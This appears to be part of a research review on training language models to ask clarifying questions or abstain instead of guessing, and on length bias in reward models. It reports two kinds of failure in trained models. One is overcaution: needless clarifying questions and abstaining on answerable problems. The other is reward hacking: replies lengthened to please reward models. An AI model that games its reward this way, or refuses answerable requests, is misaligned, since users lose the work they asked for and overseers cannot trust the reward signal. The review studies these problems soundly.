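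Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, came closer to that comparison. They used factual questions with more than one possible meaning, such as a question about "football", which could mean either of two sports. They first trained three open models to ask a clarifying question every time, then used DPO to improve the questions. One set of preferences came from an existing reward model trained on ratings of single replies. For the other, simulated users answered each clarifying question, and the preferred question was the one that led most of them to the answer they expected.

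The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many of the expected answers a model found with how many of its answers were right.

| Source of preferences | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Outcome after the user's answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead raised the three scores by 5 to 7 points, while the single-reply reward model barely changed two of them. But every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the comparison only tests how well the models choose which question to ask. The outcome-based preferences also used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, and this may explain some of the gain.

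Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly, favoring the direct answer when both worked equally well. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected from random choices with the same share of direct answers. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random).

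### How CollabLLM scores a reply

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer conversations about writing, code and math. The method simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and scores the reply by the result. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the user's goal and prompted to start with vague requests, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes.

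The score for a reply *m*ⱼ at turn *j* is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\, R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g) \,\right]$$

Here *t*₁:ⱼ is the conversation up to and including the reply, *f* is a simulated continuation and *g* is the user's goal. *R*\* is the value of the whole conversation, and 𝔼 means the average over possible continuations. Wu and colleagues estimated it from three continuations of up to two further turns each. The value of a conversation *t* has three terms:

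$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(\text{final answer},\, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + J$$

*S* measures success by comparing the final answer with a reference solution *y*_g. The second term penalizes the text that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

For code and math, the penalty per token, λ, was 0.0005. Suppose a model guesses what a program should do, and the conversation ends after 1,200 tokens with a program that fails and an engagement score of 0.4. The conversation's value is 0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If the model asks first, and the conversation ends after 800 tokens with a working program and an engagement score of 0.8, the value is 1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the model's question is rewarded for the working program it made possible.

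The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, so in a longer conversation additional text costs nothing. In the later tests, the average math conversation passed that limit with every model. (Conversations may have been shorter in training, where the simulation looked only two turns ahead.)

An example in the CollabLLM paper shows how looking ahead changes the ranking of replies. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The model without CollabLLM's training also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The simulated user later corrects these assumptions, but the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks about details such as which tool to use to split the text, and its program passes all the tests.

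A language model that judged only the helpfulness of the first replies rated the guess higher than the question. The guess looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no program. When the scoring included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

For training, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the highest-scoring replies and used DPO to teach another to prefer high-scoring replies to low-scoring ones. Two further versions continued learning during the simulation, one with DPO and one with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO.

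### Results with simulated users

In the writing task, models helped a user produce a document close to one of 100 published articles, and the document was scored on how much its wording overlapped with the article's. The other tasks used 600 programming problems and 200 difficult math problems. The table compares the version of CollabLLM that continued DPO during the simulation with two baselines, the untrained Llama model and the same model with a long prompt to ask clarifying questions.

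| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | With prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document overlap | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Math problems solved (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per code conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Tokens per math conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
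| Interactivity, code | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Interactivity, math | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the better baseline. In absolute terms, the gains were about 2 points each for documents and code and 4 points for math, which is 8 more problems solved out of 200. CollabLLM still failed most of the code and math problems. Interactivity increased much more, but this is weaker evidence because training had rewarded engagement directly.

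The drop in tokens is more relevant to overlong answers. CollabLLM's conversations used 8–18% fewer tokens than the prompted model's, so asking questions doesn't have to make a conversation longer. The training combined a length penalty with looking ahead, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

The comparison with the untrained model has another weakness, because CollabLLM learned from replies written by the stronger GPT-4o. The most direct evidence that rating one reply at a time makes models worse at collaborating is an experiment on the document task in which Wu and colleagues varied only the reward. They rewarded the immediate reply for its helpfulness, its task success, or its task success combined with efficiency and engagement. All three rewards did worse on overlap, length and interactivity than rewards that included simulated future turns. However, the experiment covered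 only one small model and one task.

CollabLLM also learned to ask when it didn't need to. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model and 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also failed to answer 27.7% of the clear questions directly, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model and 4.4% for GPT-4o. If 10 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask roughly 4 more useful clarifying questions and 16 more needless ones than the untrained model.

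### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which model it was. They rated the conversation every three turns, then rated the finished document and the whole experience.

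Documents written with CollabLLM scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 56.9% of its users rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One user complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", and another complained that CollabLLM asked for information the user had already given.

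These results show that the training also helped with real people, but the study's setup favored asking questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so someone who wanted a quick draft couldn't take the first one and leave. Participants were also asked to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once, which made them unusually cooperative and their requests underspecified by design.

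### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

A model trained with simulated users may learn to work well with them but not with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. By contrast, *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in testing assistants. Even if that is right, a simulator that ranks finished assistants well could still be a poor choice for training one.

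In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was a model they had fine-tuned on messages from real ChatGPT users.

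In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with role-play. Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when it was fine-tuned rather than role-playing.

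This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, whose role-playing simulator produced an assistant that people preferred, but the experiments differ in several ways. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant, and their reward consisted only of AI judges' scores for the conversation. Their participants also chose between two replies side by side at each turn. This meant they rated one reply at a time, which may have put useful questions at a disadvantage in this study too.

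A role-playing simulator may be good enough when it only has to supply facts. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask users about the images they want to generate. They removed up to 15 details from a full description, and a simulated user that had the full description answered the model's questions. The reward was the share of missing details the model recovered.

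With one question per missing detail, recovery rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. Without questions, recovery stayed at about 14%, so the model had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. When the model chose when to stop asking, it stopped too soon and recovered less. Training with a simulated user who could stop answering at any time had no clear advantage.

The improvement also held with human participants. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. But both models kept asking until the participant stopped them or they had asked 15 questions, so the study didn't test whether the trained model asks questions only when they are worth asking.

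### What questions cost the user

The 0.1 penalty for a question in the paint example was made up, and the effort a question really takes depends on the question. In simulated conversations, Pranav M R and colleagues' trained model wrote questions that were 22–37 words longer than before, and the answers were 7–10 words longer. Counting questions alone wouldn't measure that extra effort. Users also can't answer some questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software tasks, gives the example of asking about the internal state of a cache manager, which might be useful to know but a typical user can't report.

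Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask too many. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to ask where necessary, the share of its emotional-support replies with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the 28% for people. It still asked clarifying questions at different points than people would have.

Users seem to mind a few good questions very little. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with an assistant that either answered immediately or first asked two questions, each with two choices. The researchers had selected the questions for relevance. People who answered them were more satisfied than those who got an immediate answer (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9), felt better understood, and mostly disagreed that the questions took extra effort.

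People who had answered questions also checked the answers less carefully. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a user who had said they would install the lock themselves got a suitable plan, but delivery took two weeks and the deadline was one week. Those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

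Some extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted the preferences people had just stated, whereas the other group received options chosen at random. Acceptance of correct answers rose by a similar amount, from 61% to 76%. But the group that answered questions accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in a part they had been asked about, and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. The personal fit may have made the parts they were asked about look more reliable than they were. Satisfaction ratings like those in the CollabLLM study can therefore rise even when users miss more mistakes.

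When an agent works on several tasks at once, asking a question also takes the user's attention away from their other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the user's attention as a resource the tasks share. The agent can search for a missing detail itself, which leaves the user free to help with another task, or it can ask and continue with other work while it waits. Searching also takes time, and each failed attempt makes the next slightly less likely to succeed.

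## Training models to wait: ICPO, RLAAR and related methods

CollabLLM rewards a model's question for its effect on the rest of the conversation, but it has to simulate several conversations to score a single reply. Standard RLVR takes less computation but doesn't reward the model for asking a question. Several groups have therefore added incomplete problems to RLVR training and rewarded models for not answering them.

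### Why rewarding only right answers favors a guess

Suppose a training problem lacks a number, and the model's best guess has a 20% chance of matching the stored answer. If a match earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected rewards are

$$\text{guess: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{question: } 0$$

Even a guess with a 1% chance of a match would score higher on average than not answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about any test that marks replies right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. Its review of popular leaderboards found only one evaluation, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

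Rewarding "I don't know" on every problem can make a model abstain too often. If a right answer earns *r*, abstaining earns *b* and the model is right with probability *p*, answering has the higher expected reward only when *pr* > *b*. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this rule on elementary math with a small model that got about 70% of its answers right. If a right answer earns 1, the tipping point should therefore be a reward of about 0.7 for abstaining. The model kept answering most problems when the reward for abstaining was low enough, but ended up abstaining on at least 80% of them when it was high enough, although every problem had an answer.

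In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) give direct evidence that RLVR makes models abstain less. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, all four abstained less on three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

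Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on ordinary elementary math was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. So the training problems matter as much as the algorithm. The right mixture also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still abstained on only 4% of the word problems with the 10% mixture and needed about 30% before it abstained reliably. (Another model wrote the unanswerable versions, and a hand check found that about 13% of its attempts had failed.)

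### ICPO: a reward for any reply that isn't an answer

In *ICPO* (illocution-calibrated policy optimization), Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to conversations. Illocution is a term from the philosophy of language for what a speaker does with an utterance, such as giving an order or asking for advice.

They mix ordinary math problems with versions from which DeepSeek-V3 has deleted one or two conditions. The model writes eight replies to each problem. If the problem is incomplete, DeepSeek-V3 sorts the replies into the seven kinds that Laban and Hayashi used. The reward is

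$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the problem is complete and the answer is right} \\ 1 & \text{if the problem is incomplete and the reply clarifies, interrogates, discusses, hedges or refuses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reverses the result in the earlier GRPO example of three guesses and one question. The question now gets an advantage of +1.73, and each guess gets −0.58, including the one that happened to be correct.

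The researchers trained two Qwen models on the same problems with ordinary RLVR and with ICPO. They then tested the models on six sets of harder math problems, presented in full, and on elementary problems split into pieces. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model and training | Harder problems, complete | Elementary problems, one piece per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 16.9 | 17.0 |
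| with RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| with ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| with RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| with ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

Wang and colleagues argue that RLVR makes models more likely to get lost in conversation. It did lead them to give more premature answers when information was missing, but it also raised their accuracy in these conversations by 9 and 12 points, which the researchers attribute to better math skills. RLVR may still have widened the accuracy gap between complete and split problems, but the table can't show this because it has no scores for the elementary problems in complete form.

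The ICPO paper reports a headline average improvement of 75%, which it describes in places as a gain over RLVR. The figure matches the average gain over the untrained models, which was 93% for the smaller model and 56% for the larger. ICPO's gains over RLVR were about 26% and 17%. Ordinary RLVR alone accounts for nearly 60% of the points that ICPO added to the untrained models' scores.

Some of the rest may have little to do with waiting. During ordinary RLVR, the model's word choice becomes less varied, which could make it harder for the model to abandon a bad approach, and ICPO kept the variety higher. Other methods that aim to preserve variety also helped, even though they don't reward holding back an answer. The best of them scored 51.6 with the 7-billion-parameter model, about halfway from RLVR's 47.2 to ICPO's 55.4.

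The reward also does not depend on what the model asks, so "I can't solve this" scores the same as a request for the one missing number. In training, the model replies only once to an incomplete problem, so it never practices using the missing detail after receiving it.

### RLAAR: practice with whole conversations

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RLAAR, a method that trains models on entire conversations, with one reward for right answers and another for abstaining.

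Training begins with complete problems in a single message, then moves to conversations in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. In about 90% of these conversations, the user provides every piece, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its last answer is right. The other 10% stop before the user has provided every piece, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

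Only the last reply counts, but the model can't tell which reply will be last. An answer given while information is missing earns nothing whether the conversation stops there or continues, so abstaining is the better choice whenever the model can tell that information is missing.

Long conversations are hard at first, and a model that always fails gets no useful signal, so the researchers use a curriculum that lengthens the conversations as the model improves. They set a threshold at 80% of the model's average reward on complete problems, so an average of 0.85 gives a threshold of 0.68. The first conversations have two pieces. Each time the model's average reward on the conversations reaches the threshold, the researchers add another piece, up to five. After that, the number of pieces varies at random.

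The training problems were 1,000 in elementary math and 1,000 in programming. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B before and after training, in percent.

| Task | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 | 39.1 → 80.8 |
| Python functions | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 28.9 → 72.3 |
| Database queries | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 31.1 → 69.7 |
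| Tool calls | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 | 34.7 → 69.7 |

Li and colleagues report that the model kept an average of 75.1% of its single-message score when the pieces came one per turn, up from 62.6%. Average accuracy in those conversations rose from 50.6% to 60.6%, while single-message accuracy stayed at about 81%, so the higher share reflects a real improvement. Results on database queries improved a lot, although the training didn't include them. Results on tool calls improved little, and the model still lost almost half of its single-message score on them.

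RLAAR raised the average rate of correct abstention, the share of unfinished conversations in which the model indicates that it can't answer yet, from 33.5% to 73.4%. GPT-4o judged each reply by its meaning, so models that had never learned the word "Abstain" could also get credit. GPT-4.1 abstained correctly in 33.5% of these conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 35.6%. After RLAAR, Qwen3-8B failed to abstain in about a quarter of them.

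### How much abstention to reward

The researchers also varied the proportion of practice conversations that stop early, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Conversations that stop early | Share of single-message score kept | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
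| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Without the abstention reward, the model abstained less than before training but kept more of its score. The ICPO experiment showed the same pattern, with ordinary RLVR increasing both direct answers and accuracy. The abstention reward added another 7.6 points.

When half of the conversations stopped early, the model kept only 27% of its score, far less than before training. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model starts abstaining from everything. They measured abstention only in unfinished conversations, so only the fall in accuracy indicates how often a model abstains when it has all the information. Needless abstention can't be very common when 10% of conversations stop early, since final accuracy rose, but it may explain some of the remaining failures.

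A model can also learn to abstain without getting better at the task. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised correct abstention from 33.5% to 49.0%, but the share of its score that the model kept hardly changed (from 62.6% to 62.7%).

The curriculum also helped. Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its score with it and 63.2% without it, although the version without a curriculum apparently also trained for fewer steps. Moving through the curriculum too quickly was worse than not using one. With a threshold of 60%, the model reached the final stage in 40 steps instead of 90 but kept only 40.9% of its score.

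In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. An ordinary model assumes ten plants and answers 10. It keeps answering too early as the user adds details, and its final answer is still 10. The model trained with RLAAR replies "Abstain" until it has been told that Steve eats 6 tomatoes a day, that this is twice as many as his girlfriend eats, and that each vine produces 3 a week. It then calculates that the couple eats 9 a day, or 63 a week, and needs 21 vines.

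The RLAAR model's early replies are overlong, though not premature. The first lists several missing details under headings, including the number of plants per vine, which isn't needed to solve the problem. The second and third list much the same details. None includes a simple question for Steve's friend, such as how many tomatoes a vine produces.

### Pause or Fabricate: stopping, asking and continuing

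In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that models often write "we need to know" and, a little later, "let us assume". In their preliminary tests, more than 47% of the text came after the first sign of doubt. Their method, GRIL, trains a model to stop at that point, obtain the missing fact and then solve the problem.

They delete one sentence containing a number from a math problem. If the model tries to answer anyway, it earns nothing and the simulated user tells it that the answer is incorrect. If the model replies "insufficient information", the user supplies the deleted sentence and the model continues. Half of the training problems are complete, so the model also has to learn when not to stop. For an incomplete problem, the reward is

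$$R = 0.3 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{final answer right}]$$

where *n* is the number of turns the model spent before it stopped to ask, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (This takes the basic reward for each part to be 1.) A model that asks at once and then solves the problem earns 1. If it guesses once before asking, it earns 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85. On a complete problem, a right answer earns 1, but a needless request costs 2.

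These numbers discourage the model from asking. If it always solves the problem in the end, it loses 0.15 by guessing first when something was missing, and 2 by asking first when nothing was. Asking first is then the better choice only when the model is more than 93% sure that the problem is incomplete. This calculation depends on a simulated user who immediately says when a guess is wrong. Real users often can't do that, so a guess would harm them more than the training accounts for.

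The table shows results on elementary math problems with missing information. "Prompt" means the untrained model, told that information may be missing. Success means that the model eventually solved the problem, and length is in tokens.

| Model | Success, prompt | Success, GRIL | Noticed the gap, prompt | Noticed the gap, GRIL | Length, prompt | Length, GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.0% | 61.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% | 579 | 479 |
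| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 635 | 448 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.6% | 52.3% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 1,112 | 1,269 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 88.9% | 96.5% | 744 | 376 |

Qiu and colleagues emphasize that Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate rose from 1.8% to 61.6%, but the 1.8% was measured without the added instruction. The instruction alone raised the rate to 21.0%. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction raised it from 41.3% to 66.7%, and training added only 6 more points.

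GRIL did not make the models ask about everything. On a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B caught 86% of the incomplete ones, up from 42% before training. Of the problems it flagged as incomplete, 96% really were, about the same as before. Its score on ordinary elementary math also rose, from 52.0% to 69.7%.

The training also improved the model's use of clarifications, which had been poor enough to limit the probe gate. When Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly detected a gap and then received the missing sentence, it solved 66.9% of the problems, up from 37.3% before training. When it failed to detect the gap but received the sentence anyway, it solved 48.2%, up from 36.9%. When the simulated user mixed the missing fact with irrelevant chat, its success rate rose from 12.8% to 47.2%.

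GRIL is also one of the few methods that reduced both premature and overlong answers. Three of the four models wrote shorter replies than with the prompt alone, because they stopped before reasoning at length from an invented number. The reward for asking early probably caused much of the reduction in length. When late requests earned the same reward as early ones, the average length rose from 472 to 838 tokens. Success also rose, from 61.7% to 65.9%, so the shorter replies came with a slightly lower success rate.

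### A word or a useful question

A model can simply reply "Abstain" in a sharded conversation, but that would achieve nothing in MT-InfoSeek, where the model has to ask for each fact. GRIL has a similar weakness. The model doesn't have to say what it needs, because the simulated user supplies exactly the right sentence as soon as the model says that information is insufficient.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for both abstaining and explaining why. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identifies what is missing. If a problem asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, for example, the model has to say that *y* is undefined. A small language model compares the explanation with a stored one. On an answerable question, the model loses 1 for saying "I don't know".

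They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on example replies, then with these rewards. The share of unanswerable questions in which it identified what was missing rose from 0.6% to 37.0% after the example replies, and to 55.1% after the rewards. A version trained without the extra 0.7 for explanations still reached 50.2%.

The penalty for needless abstention mattered more. Without it, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions, compared with 20.4% with the full penalty and 18.8% before any training. Even with the penalty, training the model to abstain lowered its accuracy on answerable questions. A version that Liang and colleagues trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of answerable ones right, 10 points more than the version trained to abstain, but it abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

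These experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on math and code. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model and ordinary requests. Zhang, Bao and colleagues analyzed 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The seven models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better.

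The training method DialogGRPO rewards each question for how many missing details it recovers and how complete the later answer can be. If someone asks for a laptop recommendation, a question about both budget and intended use can receive a higher reward than a question about budget alone. A question that recovers nothing scores below the average for that point in the conversation. The trained model asked for missing information on more than 88% of vague requests and didn't ask too often on complete ones.

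This is closer to what a user needs than the word "Abstain", but the user was again simulated and had all the missing details. A stronger model with access to those details also wrote the candidate questions. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to reproduce the better questions, so it learned partly from questions written with knowledge of the answer.

### Improving recovery without rewarding abstention

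Models can also get better at these conversations without a reward for waiting. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write what a copy of itself would write if the model's earlier replies were removed from the context. For the last turn, the copy also gets the complete instruction. No program checks the answers during training. On four tasks where each turn gave one piece of the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1%.

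About two-thirds of that gain remained when the researchers trained only on the last turn, not the middle turns. For this method, learning to answer well from a messy conversation mattered more than learning to write better replies earlier in it.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the same short training of 100 steps with ordinary GRPO and with RLSTA, Chen and colleagues' method for dropping bad reasoning. GRPO reached 55.2% and RLSTA 57.6%. On math, RLSTA gained 6.5 points, much less than the 22 points Chen and colleagues reported for the same model with their own training and test. The comparison did not include ICPO or RLAAR, so it doesn't show whether MAIGO does better than a reward for abstention.

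*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) trains the model to keep a short set of notes, an approach closer to consolidation. The model rewrites the notes at every turn and learns through RLVR which ones lead to right answers. On elementary math, this recovered up to 60 points of the accuracy lost when the context arrived in pieces, and worked better than training on the full history.

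Models still need some training in recovery, because a reward for waiting doesn't help when a request looks complete and the user later corrects it, as in Chen and colleagues' tests with wrong values.

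## The experiment that rewarded length alone

GRIL shortened most models' replies, partly because it rewarded them for stopping early. Preference training usually lengthens replies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined whether the longer replies are also better. In one test, they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on a reply's length. Models trained with this formula did about as well as models trained with a real reward model.

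The experiment used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. But the researchers ran the whole training process themselves, so they could change one part at a time.

### Three sets of comparisons

The experiment used three public collections of paired replies. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations with an assistant. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that made one of them worse, such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

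For each collection, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to raise a chat model's scores.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Longer reply counts as better | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
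| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations compare eight replies to the same prompt, so they don't arise because some questions need longer answers than others.

Before PPO, the model answered a WebGPT question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, its answer also covered discomfort, the risk of injury, favorite sleeping positions, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the model had wrongly chosen paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but also explained other uses of magnetic separation.

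### How much of the gain came from length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped replies by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each range.

Suppose short replies score 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, and long replies score 2.0 before and 2.1 after. If the share of long replies rises from 10% to 90%, the average score rises from 1.1 to 2.0. Scores at each length rose by only 0.1, which is 11% of the total gain of 0.9. The rest comes from writing long replies more often.

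In the experiment, improvement at equal length made up 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT replies from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack's share may be high partly because its replies were already close to a length cap before PPO and had little room to grow.

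These percentages measure reward, not how useful the replies were. If longer replies are better, some of the gain from length reflects a real improvement in quality.

### A formula in place of the reward model

For the test that gives this section its name, Singhal and colleagues used the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where len(*y*) is the length of the reply and *L* is a target, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, a reply of 156 tokens earns 1, and replies of 78 or 234 tokens both earn 0.5. The words in the reply make no difference.

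AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, then compared the trained models' replies with those of the starting model. The table shows how often each trained model won and, in brackets, the average length of its replies in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
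| Length formula, no penalty for drifting | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight replies, no PPO | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula reproduced most of the improvement on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. The simulated annotators may prefer long text, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies on WebGPT and RLCD gave longer text than training with the formula, yet won only about half the time.

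Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting prevents the model from reaching the target with repetitive filler, so it learns to write more descriptive replies. If that's right, a reward for length can improve content as a side effect. The result is therefore better evidence that the reward models were weak than that long replies are useless. Even after training on tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward models barely outperformed a formula that ignores the text.

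In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that models pad replies with repetition and empty phrases, but Singhal and colleagues didn't measure how much of the added text was padding.

### How length gets into a reward model

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounding factor, meaning that it goes along with what people are judging. Someone might choose a reply because it explains more, and that reply is often the longer one. The reward model learns only from the choice, so it can predict many of the choices by favoring longer replies, without assessing the explanation. Annotators may also like length for its own sake. Shen and colleagues treat this as likely but don't measure it.

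A small imbalance in the comparisons can have a large effect. In WebGPT, the longer reply wins 55.7% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that had learned only this pattern would score the longer reply 0.23 points higher, while still predicting that people choose the shorter one 44% of the time. But reinforcement learning maximizes the score, so it would push toward longer replies on every prompt.

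Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each pair during training. On most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer reply, including the confident mistakes. After training, the WebGPT reward model chose the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, only about 6 points better than always choosing the longer one.

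A small additional test supports the paper's view that the reward model is the main source of the problem. A reward model trained on judgements of which reply was less harmful gave slightly lower scores to longer replies (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO with this reward model did not increase length. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens replies therefore depends on what it rewards.

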